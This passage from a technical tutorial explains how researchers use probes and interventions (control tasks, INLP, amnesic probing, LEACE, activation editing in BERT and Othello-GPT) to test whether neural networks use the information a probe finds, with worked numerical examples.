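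Pretrained vectors do not explain all of the probes' accuracy. When the researchers repeated the comparison between control and ordinary data with random initial vectors, the probes still scored between 61% and 71%, and scores for the two kinds of training differed by only about a quarter of a point on average. Correlated features are a likely source of the remaining accuracy. Words such as "had" and "yesterday" tend to occur in sentences about the past, so a network that distinguishes words to compare two sentences will also preserve these clues to tense.

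Finally, training may not push the network to discard information. To test this, the researchers replaced English with strings of the letters a, b and c. Every string began with a or b, and the premise "implied" the hypothesis if both began with the same letter. The probe had to predict whether a string contained a c. The researchers controlled where the c's occurred in the network's training data, always placing them after the first letter.

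| Strings that contained a c in training | What the c revealed | Accuracy on the task | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random half | nothing | 100 | 90.3 |
| Premises beginning with a | the premise's first letter | 100 | 93.6 |
| All strings beginning with a | each string's first letter | 100 | 91.1 |
| Both strings, whenever the answer was yes | the answer | 100 | 100 |

These figures are for a BiLSTM, and always giving the more common answer would score 50.2% on the probe's task. In the first row, the letter c is noise. The network solves its task perfectly and can't benefit from recording c, yet a probe detects it with about 90% accuracy. The score is almost the same in the third row, where detecting c is enough to solve the whole task. The probe's accuracy therefore barely distinguishes a property that is useless to the network from one that is sufficient for the task.

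With fewer hidden units, the BiLSTM remained as good at the task, but the probe became less accurate at finding c. Smaller networks seem to have less room for incidental information. Enlarging the probe did not reliably raise its accuracy, so an overly powerful probe alone does not explain the result.

Ravichander and colleagues also tried to make the network discard c by training it to defeat a second classifier that looked for c. With one setting, that classifier's accuracy on the random c's fell to 49.4%, but a newly trained probe still identified them 94.5% of the time. No setting they tried removed the noise. They add that if a network solves its task without the property, it didn't need the property, but if it fails, the failure may have other causes.

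Networks sometimes lose information in training. In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), image-recognition networks learned from pictures in which two features, such as shape and texture, each predicted the label perfectly. After training, one feature was always much easier to decode than the other. When the pair was shape and texture, texture was harder to decode from one layer than before training. The feature that was easier to decode after training was also easier to decode from untrained networks. This suggests that how easily a feature can be extracted before training may influence which feature a network learns to rely on.

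### Which of two features a network comes to rely on

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-trained Models*, tested this idea in language models. They started from a puzzle about fine-tuning, the further training of an existing network on a specific task. After fine-tuning on MultiNLI, BERT classifies "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because the two sentences share all their words. This shortcut often works in training, since about 90% of the training pairs with this kind of overlap have the answer "implies". But a better feature, who did what to whom, seems to be available too, since probes can recover it from BERT's activations with over 90% accuracy.

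In their experiments, a target feature always determines the correct label, and a spurious feature usually accompanies it. The researchers vary the share of training examples in which the spurious feature occurs without the target feature, which are evidence against relying on it. They then measure how well the network classifies new examples, including ones with only the spurious feature. They say the network "uses" a feature when its predictions are consistent with that feature, and they state that this is not a causal claim.

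The experiments measure extractability by computing each feature's description length with the online code of Voita and Titov, then dividing the spurious feature's length by the target's. A ratio above 1 means that the target is easier to extract than the spurious feature. In the first experiment, an LSTM classified sequences of ten numbers, and the spurious feature was the presence of the number 2. When the target was the presence of the number 1, the ratio was 1.26, and the LSTM learned to rely on the target alone once 0.1% of the examples contradicted the spurious feature. When the target was that the first and last numbers were equal, the ratio was 0.001, and the LSTM failed to learn to rely on the target alone even when a large share of the examples contradicted the spurious feature.

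The main experiment used 20 pairs of features in generated English sentences, which the networks had to classify as grammatical or not. For example, "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" is grammatical because the verb agrees with "teachers". In the training data for this pair, the spurious sign of a grammatical sentence was a singular noun just before the verb, like "lawyer" here. The table gives the rank correlation, across the feature pairs, between the ratio and the fine-tuned network's average test score.

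| Network | Correlation |
|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.83 |
| BERT | 0.79 |
| GPT-2 | 0.73 |
| T5, another pretrained transformer | 0.57 |
| LSTM with GloVe vectors | 0.14 |

The four pretrained transformers needed less evidence to rely on the target feature when it was easier to extract relative to the spurious feature. When this ratio was high, they relied on the target even if no training example contradicted the spurious feature. For T5, the description length of the target alone predicted the score better (−0.91) than the ratio did.

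Two details weaken this as evidence about probes. Lovering and colleagues trained the whole network when measuring description length, so they measured how quickly it learns a feature instead of what a separate probe can extract from fixed activations. They also estimated the target's extractability by training the network to separate sentences with both features from sentences with only the spurious one. Fine-tuning on data with counterexamples teaches a similar distinction, so part of the correlation may come from measuring similar learning twice. They acknowledge that they have not shown that extractability is the cause, and suggest testing this by using intermediate training to alter it.

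Belinkov contrasts this study by Lovering and colleagues with evidence that probe results do not always match network behaviour. It is still compatible with the control datasets, because the two studies examine different stages and make different comparisons. Ravichander and colleagues tested whether a high probe score on a trained network meant that the property had been useful, and found that it did not. Lovering and colleagues took two features that could both help with a task and predicted which one further training would favour. They hypothesised that this depends on both how easily each feature can be extracted and what evidence the labels provide. In the experiment with random c's, the letter was easy to extract but had no connection with the labels, so Lovering and colleagues' results do not imply that the network should have used it.

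On this view, extractability is a measure of inductive bias, meaning a learner's preference among rules that fit its training data equally well. *Probing as Quantifying the Inductive Bias of Pre-trained Representations* (2021) similarly proposes using probing to measure inductive bias. A model may represent a feature before it prefers to rely on it. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) checked that versions of RoBERTa represented both a grammatical and a superficial feature, then fine-tuned the models on data that either feature could explain. The models learned useful features early in pretraining but needed far more data to prefer the grammatical ones. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the finding about extractability to networks that learn from rewards.

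### Adding a known signal to the activations

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can report on their own internal computation. The researchers know what information is present because they put it there. A model reads nine short numbered sentences, and the researchers add the same vector to the activation of every word token in one of them, without changing the text. The model then has to answer which sentence was altered, and the researchers take the number from 1 to 9 that it scores highest. On the same trials, a nine-way linear probe predicts the altered sentence from the activation at the last token of the prompt. Chance accuracy is 11.1% for both the model and the probe.

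The model was OLMo 3 32B, whose developers have released weights from many stages of training. In the table, the added vector is four times as long as a typical activation at that layer, and the probe reads layer 24 of 64.

| Stage of training | Layer of the change | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 0 | 98.3 | 11.1 |
| Released base model | 0 | 99.1 | 89.6 |
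| Released base model | 6 | 83.1 | 37.7 |

Early in training, the location of the change could be decoded almost perfectly, while the model's answers were at chance. By the end, the model could usually report the location, but much less reliably when the change was at layer 6. A low score for a model's answers in one setting is therefore weak evidence that it cannot locate such changes.

The probe scored 37.2% even before the network was trained, against 11.3% for a control with shuffled labels. A separate test used three networks with random weights and gave them no instructions or question. With an added vector eight times the typical length, a probe still identified the altered sentence 21.5% of the time after 256 further tokens of text, compared with a score of 10.9% without the vector. Random weights can evidently carry a strong signal forward. With a vector of typical length added at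 layer 0, the probe on the OLMo model scored only 18.3% before the model was trained and 76.9% after it had trained on 8.4 billion tokens, so early training made the signal much easier to extract.

The gap between 98.3% and 11.1% does not mean that the early model had knowledge it was failing to report. The probe learned from 288 labelled trials, while the model received no examples. After so little training, the model may not have been able to follow the question. Its scores for the nine answers may also have contained some information about the location, as in the earlier example of a network that always gives the first answer.

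The test is artificial, since ordinary text does not produce a sudden change several times the size of an activation. Rubin and colleagues also chose the main setting after seeing results from many others. The probes from the random networks depended on the prompt's format. They scored 20.6% to 28.9% on new numbered sentences, but only 11.1% to 12.2% on the same sentences without the numbers.

In the test without a question, Rubin and colleagues blocked later tokens from attending to the altered sentence, and the signal vanished from those tokens. This shows that the signal reaches them through attention, but it does not show whether the model's answer depends on the features that the probe uses.

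## Erasing or editing what a probe has found

A linear probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations, so a researcher can use the probe to change activations as well as read them. The researcher can erase a property by removing whatever the probe relied on, or edit it by moving the activation until the probe's prediction changes. The rest of the network then runs on the changed activation, and the researcher compares its output with the normal one. This tests whether the network uses the information, provided the change affects the intended property and little else.

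### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, wanted to stop classifiers from basing their decisions on properties such as gender or race. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations.
2. Remove from every activation h its component along the probe's weights w:

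h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

3. Train a new probe on the changed activations and remove its direction too.
4. Continue until no new linear probe does better than always giving the most common answer.

w·h is the probe's weighted sum, and ‖w‖² is the squared length of w. After step 2, w·h′ is zero for every input, so the old probe gives them all the same score. The vectors for which w·h is zero make up the probe's nullspace. In matrix form, step 2 is h′ = Ph, where P = I − wwᵀ/‖w‖². If the property has more than two values, the probe has a direction for each value, and each round removes all of these directions.

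One round of erasure is often not enough, because several directions can carry part of the same information. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, (2z + t, t), where z is the subject's number (+1 for plural, −1 for singular), t is the tense (+1 for past, −1 for present), and the two are independent. The last column shows LEACE, a different method discussed below.

| Sentence | Activation | After one round | After two rounds | After LEACE |
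|---|---|---|---|---|
| plural, past | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| plural, present | (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| singular, past | (−1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| singular, present | (−3, −1) | (−2, −2) | (0, 0) | (−1, −1) |

The first probe for number has weights (1, −1). It subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which gives 2z, so it is always right. After the first projection, a new probe with weights (1, 1) can still classify the first and last rows correctly but is at chance on the other two, so its accuracy averages 75%. Removing this second direction leaves nothing of the activation, so tense is lost along with number, even though the aim was to remove only number. The damage is extreme because this activation has only two dimensions, but the same thing can happen on a smaller scale in BERT's 768.

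Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether INLP could remove the difference between GloVe vectors for words with male and female associations. A linear classifier could tell them apart with 100% accuracy at first and 49.3% after 35 rounds. An MLP's accuracy was still 85.0% after those rounds. INLP removes only what a linear probe can find, and a network with non-linear layers may be able to use what remains.

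### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to test which linguistic properties BERT relies on to predict words. They erased a property from BERT's last layer, passed the changed activations to the final step that turns them into word predictions, and measured how many predictions were still right. In the first experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict, and 94% of its predictions were right before any erasure.

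Any large change to the activations is likely to do some harm, so Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions as a control. The last column of the table is the difference between the two results, in percentage points.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random removal | Word accuracy, erasure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
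| Grammatical relation | 76.00 | 11.44 | 738 | 12.31 | 7.05 | 5.26 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.50 | 13.22 | 585 | 56.47 | 12.31 | 44.16 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.34 | 31.76 | 264 | 89.65 | 61.92 | 27.73 |
| Type of named entity | 93.53 | 86.09 | 133 | 92.56 | 83.14 | 9.42 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.12 | 59.25 | 36 | 93.75 | 94.21 | −0.46 |
| End of a phrase | 83.09 | 58.51 | 22 | 93.86 | 94.32 | −0.46 |

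The phrase boundaries are the clearest case of a property that a probe can extract but that the next step, word prediction, does not need. Probes find them far more often than guessing would, yet erasing them very slightly improved word prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use this information in earlier layers and no longer need it in the last one.

They also report that probe accuracy does not correlate with a property's importance (the rank correlation was about 0.09 in absolute value). This is weaker evidence than the phrase-boundary result, partly because it covers only six properties. Ranking the properties by total damage also gives exactly the same order as ranking them by the number of directions removed, from grammatical relations at the top to phrase ends at the bottom. If the properties are ranked instead by how much the damage differs from that of random removal,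 the correlation with probe accuracy is about 0.6. Elazar and colleagues decline to rank the properties by importance because the amount removed varies so much.

The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because erasing them required removing 738 directions from a 768-dimensional space, and removing as many random directions harmed the model's predictions nearly as much. For parts of speech, erasure did far more harm than random removal, so the directions the probes found clearly mattered to the predictions.

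A second control tests whether erasure removed more than the property. Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the network as extra input and retrained the final step. Accuracy returned to above 92% for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached only 73.8%. Retraining can improve accuracy even when nothing has been erased, which makes this control somewhat easier to pass.

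In a second experiment, BERT predicted hidden words from their context, as it does in training. Erasing information about the 12 part-of-speech tags lowered its accuracy from 57% to 33%, but the effect depended on the kind of word. Accuracy fell from 78.0% to 4.3% on conjunctions and from 82.3% to 16.6% on determiners such as "the", but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns. After the erasure, BERT often predicted content words in place of grammatical ones, for instance "rotate" instead of "and". It predicted a noun or verb in place of 3,982 of 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, up from 200 before the erasure. These mistakes are what one would expect if BERT had lost part-of-speech information, and they are better evidence that it uses this information than a fall in overall accuracy is.

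Erasing a property from earlier layers shows that the layer where it is easiest to extract is not necessarily the one where the network depends on it most. When BERT could see a word, probes predicted its part of speech with over 80% accuracy from every layer, but erasing it did the most harm at layer 11. When the word was hidden, erasure did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes did well only towards the last layers.

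### Erasing with as small a change as possible

INLP may take dozens of rounds because it removes whatever direction each probe happens to find. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proved that an eraser prevents linear probes from learning anything about a property if and only if it makes the average activation the same for every value of that property.

The proof uses the fact that a linear probe's average score over a class equals its score for the class's average activation. Probes normally minimise a convex loss, such as cross-entropy, so replacing every score in a class with the class average cannot raise the total loss. If all the classes have the same average activation, they also have the same average score, and no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than the best probe that gives every input the same score.

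For a property with two values, removing the difference between the average representations for each value is therefore enough. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) had already tried this by projecting out the direction from one average to the other. On gender in word vectors, a single projection protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and it changed the similarities between other words less.

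LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the averages equal while moving the activations as little as possible, measured by the average squared distance. The formula is

r(h) = h − W⁺ P W (h − μ)

where μ is the average activation. The matrix W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions and the coordinates are uncorrelated. P then keeps only the part that correlates with the property, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. LEACE subtracts the result from the original activation.

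In the earlier example, the average activations are (2, 0) for plural and (−2, 0) for singular. Projecting out the line between them sets the first coordinate to zero and leaves (0, t), at an average squared distance of 5 from the original activation. LEACE subtracts only 2z from the first coordinate, which removes number but keeps tense. The result is (t, t), at a squared distance of 4. To do this, LEACE measures number along the direction (1, −1), like the first probe, but subtracts it along (1, 0), the line between the averages.

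The guarantee covers probes that minimise a convex loss, but not every linear rule. Suppose a weighted sum gives 0 for every singular sentence, and for plural sentences gives −1 three quarters of the time and +3 the rest. The average is 0 for both groups, so logistic regression learns nothing. But a rule that labels a sentence plural when the sum is below −0.5 is right on every singular sentence and three quarters of the plural ones. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that AUROC can also be above chance when the averages are equal.

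Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT with visible words and 18 tags. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, and a linear classifier could still predict the tags better than chance. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. It had little effect on word prediction when applied before layer 8 and the largest effect at layer 11. Elazar and colleagues had also identified layer 11, after allowing for the effect of random removal. INLP did the most harm at layer 6, but it had removed so much that Belrose and colleagues did not think the harm could be attributed to the loss of part-of-speech information.

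Because LEACE changes the activations so little, they could also use it to erase a property from every layer in turn, which they call concept scrubbing. They fit an eraser at the first layer, run the changed activations through to the second, fit a new eraser there, and so on. The table shows prediction loss, in bits per byte of text, for some of the language models from which they scrubbed part-of-speech information. SAL is an older eraser that also gives equal averages but does not adjust for correlations between coordinates. The last column shows the loss from predicting words by their frequency alone.

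| Model | Unchanged | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Word frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues take this as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded parts of speech. They point out that using SAL alone would have led them to overestimate this reliance. LEACE may overestimate it too. The scrubbed Pythia 12B does worse than a model that ignores context. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still be able to use the topic and the neighbouring words, so the scrubbing must have disrupted something else.

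### When erasure removes too much or too little

An erasure experiment can give a false positive if the probe relies on something that correlates with the property. Kumar and colleagues proved that this can happen, then tested the consequences on classifiers that did not depend on the property. One classifier judged whether a hypothesis contradicts a premise. The property to remove was the presence of negation words such as "no" and "never", which are more common in contradictions. To make the classifier ignore negation, the researchers trained it on data in which negation never varied.

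If the classifier ignores negation, removing negation should not affect it. But when INLP was used to remove negation, with data in which negation and contradiction were correlated, the classifier's accuracy eventually fell to chance. This didn't happen only when there was no correlation at all. In similar tests on two sets of tweets, accuracy fell below 60%. Amnesic probing would have led to the wrong conclusion that these classifiers used the removed property.

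Stopping early did not solve the problem. In an artificial dataset, the task was to detect number words and the unwanted property was sentence length, and the two labels agreed in 80% of the examples. By the time INLP began to lower accuracy on the task, changing a sentence's length changed the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal. The first projections had mixed the two kinds of information, so a classifier that had ignored sentence length now depended on it.

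LEACE does not avoid this problem either. It removes all linear correlation with the property, so if gender correlates with profession in the data, erasing gender also removes some information about profession. The loss can be small. In BERT's activations for short biographies, erasing gender with LEACE lowered a profession classifier's accuracy only from 79.3% to 77.3%. A newer method, SPLINCE, is designed to limit this loss. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes it as adding to LEACE's condition a requirement that the activations keep their covariance with the main task's label.

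Erasure can also fail to remove the property. Suppose one coordinate is +1 for female nurses and male doctors, and −1 for male nurses and female doctors. If the four groups are equally common, men and women have the same average, so LEACE changes nothing. But anyone who knows that a person is a nurse can tell their gender from this coordinate. Ravfogel and colleagues had noticed the problem and, in some experiments, trained each INLP probe on people from a single profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* formalizes this by requiring equal averages within each class of the main task.

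A deep network may recover a property after it is erased from one layer. When Elazar and colleagues erased parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. The later layers may have made non-linear traces of the property linear again, or worked it out from correlated information. In such cases, erasing a property may have little effect on the output even if the network uses it, because the network has another way to get it.

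Non-linear erasure would address part of this problem. *Shielded Representations* (2023) uses the gradients of a non-linear probe to decide what to remove from each activation. But Belrose and colleagues report that erasers fitted to one kind of non-linear function work poorly against others. They conjecture that no practical method can protect against all non-linear probes without destroying other information, unless the researcher knows in detail how the data arose.

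Finally, even a precise erasure may produce activations that never occurred in training. In the two-coordinate example, LEACE leaves (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which no sentence originally had. The later layers learned to process the original activations, so their response to new ones may have little to do with the missing property. INLP also shortens the activations with each projection, and Kumar and colleagues prove that enough projections can reduce every activation to zero. Removing random directions is only a partial control for this, because activations may normally vary much less along random directions than along the ones a probe selects.

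### Editing number and syntax

Editing allows a more specific prediction than erasing. If a network uses the information a probe has found about grammatical number, changing that information from singular to plural should make the network choose a plural verb. General damage to the activations might make the network perform worse, but we wouldn't expect it to favor plural verbs.

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, tested this in an LSTM language model. The model had to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb separated from its subject by several words, which can include nouns of the opposite number, as in "the key to the cabinets". The researchers trained diagnostic classifiers to predict the verb's number from the model's activations. On the second layer's memory cell, which carries information from word to word, the classifiers were 91% accurate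 for sentences in which the model chose the right form and 65% accurate for those in which it chose the wrong one. When the model chose wrongly, the information about number was already less reliable just after the subject.

Giulianelli and colleagues therefore stopped the model after the subject and changed its activations slightly so that the classifiers' predictions moved towards the correct number. They used the gradient to find the direction in which a small change in the activations would reduce the classifiers' error fastest. Then they let the model read the rest of the sentence.

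| Sentences | Correct verb, no change | Correct verb, after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 41 original sentences | 78.1 | 85.4 |
| 369 nonsense versions | 70.7 | 75.6 |

The improvement is only three more sentences in the first row, but 18 in the second. For "An official estimate issued in 2003", the unchanged model slightly preferred "suggest", and the edited one clearly preferred "suggests". The probabilities of the words in between hardly changed. Giulianelli and colleagues conclude that their classifiers detect features the LSTM actually uses. The edit does show that later steps respond to these features, but the gain in accuracy is partly due to the researchers, who supplied the correct answer.

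Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, edited syntax in BERT using sentences with two valid structures. In "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling", the missing word could be "were", if she saw both of them falling, or "was", if "the dog was falling" is a separate clause. Both words are grammatical, so the researchers could test whether BERT would follow whichever structure they put into its activations.

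One study used Hewitt and Manning's structural probes for distance and depth in the syntax tree, and also trained distance probes with two and three layers. For each sentence, it kept the probe fixed and adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe's prediction matched a chosen tree as closely as possible. It then ran the model's remaining layers on the adjusted activations.

Using the three-layer distance probe to edit embeddings toward the plural structure made plural verbs more likely, and the effect was significant at layers 6 to 14, among others. Plural verbs were less likely after edits toward the singular structure than after edits toward the plural one. A second set of sentences, with a different ambiguity, gave similar results. The linear distance probe also worked, but less well. The depth probe predicted depth accurately, but edits made with it had no consistent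 effect. BERT therefore seems to use something like the distances between words, while the depth probe may depend on features that matter less to BERT's predictions.

The same probes also did well on a version of BERT fine-tuned to answer questions. Tucker and colleagues asked it questions such as "Who had the telescope?" about "The girl saw the boy with the telescope". The answer depended more on which layer they edited than on which structure they chose, and no probe gave consistent results. They suggest that this model may not use the syntax that probes can extract from it, but accept that the experiment cannot prove this, because the model might use syntax encoded in a different way or recover it from elsewhere.

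The stronger results with three-layer probes count against a general preference for simple ones. A flexible probe may have computed the answer itself, but this is less of a concern if edits made with the probe change the network's output as predicted, because the later layers then also respond to the features it found.

### The board in Othello-GPT

A board game allows a stricter test of edits because its rules determine exactly how the output should change. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move turns over at least one of the opponent's discs. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from a sequence of square names. The network received no information about the board or the rules.

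Othello-GPT, trained on 20 million random games, gave an illegal move as its top prediction only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. Memorisation alone does not explain this, because another copy, trained only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02% on the full range of games.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. The table gives the probes' error rates at several of the eight layers. A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong about half the time.

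| Probe and network | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, untrained | 26.7 | 27.6 | 28.3 | 28.7 | 28.9 |
| Linear, trained | 21.9 | 20.4 | 21.1 | 22.2 | 23.1 |
| MLP, untrained | 25.5 | 25.5 | 26.0 | 26.2 | 26.4 |
| MLP, trained | 11.3 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 4.6 |

The MLP probe is wrong on 1.7% of squares at layer 7, while the same kind of probe on an untrained network is wrong on about 26%, so the probe cannot be working out the board from the list of moves by itself. The linear probe does hardly better on the trained network than on an untrained one. Occupied squares are easy to identify because each move names one. A probe that recognised all the empty squares and guessed the colour of the others would be wrong about a quarter of the time, so the linear probes seem to have extracted little about colour.

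To test whether the network uses the board, the researchers changed one square at a time. Suppose the probe finds a white disc on a square. They adjusted the activation x with steps of gradient descent on the probe's error for a board B′ in which that disc is black:

x′ = x − α ∂L(probe(x), B′)/∂x

where L is the cross-entropy and α sets the size of the step. The probe's weights stay fixed. Turning over one disc makes some moves legal and others illegal, so the researchers could compare the network's predictions with the legal moves on B′.

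Li, Hopkins and colleagues expected a change at a single layer to have little effect, because later layers also draw on the unchanged activations from earlier moves. They therefore edited the activations at a chosen layer and repeated the edit at every layer above it, always at the position of the latest move. The network's predictions changed to fit the edited board, and they concluded that the representation of the board can control the output, at least in certain situations. This is strong evidence that the network uses the representation, because a random disturbance would be unlikely to produce the legal moves of one particular alternative position. The need to repeat the edit also shows that an experiment that changes only one layer could miss a real dependence.

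The study concluded that the network had no linear representation of the board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda et al., 2023) found one in the same trained network by changing the labels. Discs were labelled "mine" if they belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if they belonged to the opponent, instead of "black" and "white".

Converting between the two sets of labels is the earlier problem of comparing signs. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let c be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when m and c have the same sign. If the network stores m and c along two directions, a linear probe can extract "mine or yours" perfectly but cannot extract the colour, while an MLP probe can compute the colour from m and c. "Mine or yours"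 is also more useful for choosing a move, because the same rule applies whichever player's turn it is.

The first linear probes therefore did poorly because of the property the researchers chose to probe for. The finding also makes editing simpler, because a researcher can change a disc's linear encoding by moving the activation along one direction. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) has since used new probing methods to test whether several other language models learn the board.

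### Directions that classify equally well

Even when a model represents a property linearly, a good linear probe may not give the best direction for editing it. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied how language models represent the truth of simple statements. They used standard linear probes and also mass-mean probing, which subtracts the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. They then moved activations along each direction and tested whether this changed which statements the models labelled true. The mass-mean directions affected the output more than the other probes' directions, although they were about equally good for classification.

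The two-coordinate example shows how this can happen. The best probe for number has weights (1, −1), while the difference between the averages is (4, 0). Adding (4, 0) to the activation for a singular sentence in the past tense, (−1, 1), gives (3, 1), the activation for a plural sentence in the past tense. Moving along the probe's direction until its score changes from −2 to +2 instead gives (1, −1), the activation for a plural sentence in the present tense, so this edit changes the tense as well as the number. The same edit takes the singular present, (−3, −1), to (−1, −3), which matches none of the four sentence types.

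To classify number accurately, the probe must cancel out the effect of tense on the first coordinate, so it gives the second coordinate a negative weight. Its direction therefore doesn't match the difference between the averages, and an edit along it changes tense as well as number. The difference between the averages would include part of the tense direction if plural sentences were more often in the past tense in the researcher's data. An edit along either direction needs balanced data and a check that other properties have stayed the same.

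Marks and Tegmark conclude from their probes and interventions that sufficiently large language models represent truth linearly. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest how this representation could arise and why a model would use it. They trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tended to occur together, as did false ones, so knowing whether the first statement was true helped to predict the next. The network memorised individual facts within a few training steps. Only much later did it learn to separate true from false linearly, which improved its predictions. Experiments on pretrained language models supported this pattern.

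## How probe results and interventions compare as evidence

Marks and Tegmark relied on both a probe that classifies statements accurately and an intervention that changes the model's output. These two kinds of result can mislead in different ways. The table's third column gives the most likely way the claim could be wrong even though the experiment worked, and the last column gives the control that tests for it.

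| Result | Claim it supports | Main alternative explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| High probe accuracy | The property is present in the activations and, if the probe is simple, easy to extract | The probe learned the task from its own examples, or relied on a correlated property | Train the same probe on a random network and on the input words alone; test it on data without the correlation |
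| High selectivity | The probe is not just memorising a label for each word | The probe uses a different shortcut, such as position in the text | Design a control task for that shortcut |
| Erasure harms the output | The behaviour needs the erased information | Erasure also removed other information, or damaged the activations in general | Erase as much at random; check that other properties survive |
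| Editing changes the output as predicted | Changing the information is enough to change the behaviour | The edit also changed a correlated property | Balance the data; check that the edit leaves other properties alone |
| Patching carries a behaviour from one run to another | The patched part is enough to change the behaviour | The patch opened a route that the network does not normally use | Patch the whole component; remove the part of the direction that cannot affect the output |

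The first two rows concern only the activations, so they cannot show that the network uses the property, even with every control in place. The other three rows cover tests of what the network does next, but under conditions the researcher has created. The researcher still has to argue that the network works the same way without interference.

### Necessary and sufficient

Erasure tests whether a behaviour needs a piece of information. Editing and patching test whether changing the information is enough to change the behaviour. The two kinds of test can give opposite results for the same network.

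Suppose a network stores the subject's grammatical number twice, in coordinates b and c, which are both +1 for plural and −1 for singular. The table compares two invented rules for choosing the verb.

| Activation (b, c) | Plural verb if 2b + c > 0 | Plural verb if b + c > 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plural subject, unchanged (1, 1) | plural | plural |
| Plural subject, b erased (0, 1) | plural | singular |
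| Singular subject, unchanged (−1, −1) | singular | singular |
| Singular subject, b edited (1, −1) | plural | singular |

Under the first rule, erasing b does nothing because c is an adequate backup, but editing b changes the verb. Under the second rule, erasing b changes the verb for plural subjects, but editing b alone doesn't change it for singular ones. Both networks use b, but a researcher who ran only one test would miss this in one of the networks.

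Similar things happen in real networks. After amnesic probing erased part-of-speech information from earlier layers of BERT, later layers could partly recover it. Editing Othello-GPT's representation of the board required repeating the edit at each later layer.

A successful edit is also limited evidence of how a model works without the edit. If adding a vector makes a model write about bridges, its later layers respond to that vector, but the model may rely on something else when it writes about bridges unedited.

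### How much each result should change one's mind

An invented example shows why a successful intervention is usually stronger evidence than a high probe score. Suppose a researcher thinks it 50% likely that a network uses some property. The first two columns of figures give the probability of each result if the network uses the property and if it doesn't. The last column uses Bayes' rule to give the updated probability that the network uses the property. Because the starting probability is 50%, this is the first figure divided by the sum of the first two.

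| Result | If used | If not used | Probability of use after the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| High probe score | 0.95 | 0.6 | 61% |
| Specific intervention effect | 0.8 | 0.1 | 89% |
| Low probe score | 0.05 | 0.4 | 11% |
| No specific effect | 0.2 | 0.9 | 18% |

A high probe score is likely whether or not the network uses the property, so it is only weak evidence of use. The figure of 0.6 is invented, but Ravichander and colleagues found that probes could easily extract properties that were useless for a network's task. A specific effect, such as a switch to plural verbs after an edit towards plural, is eight times as likely if the network uses the property, because general damage from the edit would rarely produce that change.

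With these figures, a low probe score is stronger evidence against use than a failed intervention is. But this assumes that when the network uses a property, the probe has only a 5% chance of missing it. Linear probes for black and white discs in Othello-GPT did badly even though the network represented the board. If the chance of a miss were 30%, a low score would lower the probability of use only to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.4), or 43%.

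The ratios for the two positive results can be multiplied only if the results are independent given the answer. The probe score favours use by 0.95/0.6, about 1.6 to 1, and the intervention favours it by 8 to 1, so multiplying them would give about 12.7 to 1, a probability of 93%. But the results are not independent if the researcher took the direction for the intervention from the probe, because a failed probe gives a meaningless direction, and an edit along it will probably do nothing specific.

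In the extreme case, a specific effect occurs only when the probe has scored well. The effect then implies the high score, so the chance of seeing both results is the same as the chance of seeing the effect, which is 0.8 if the model uses the information and 0.1 if it doesn't. The probability of use stays at 89%, and treating the probe score as further evidence would count the same evidence twice.

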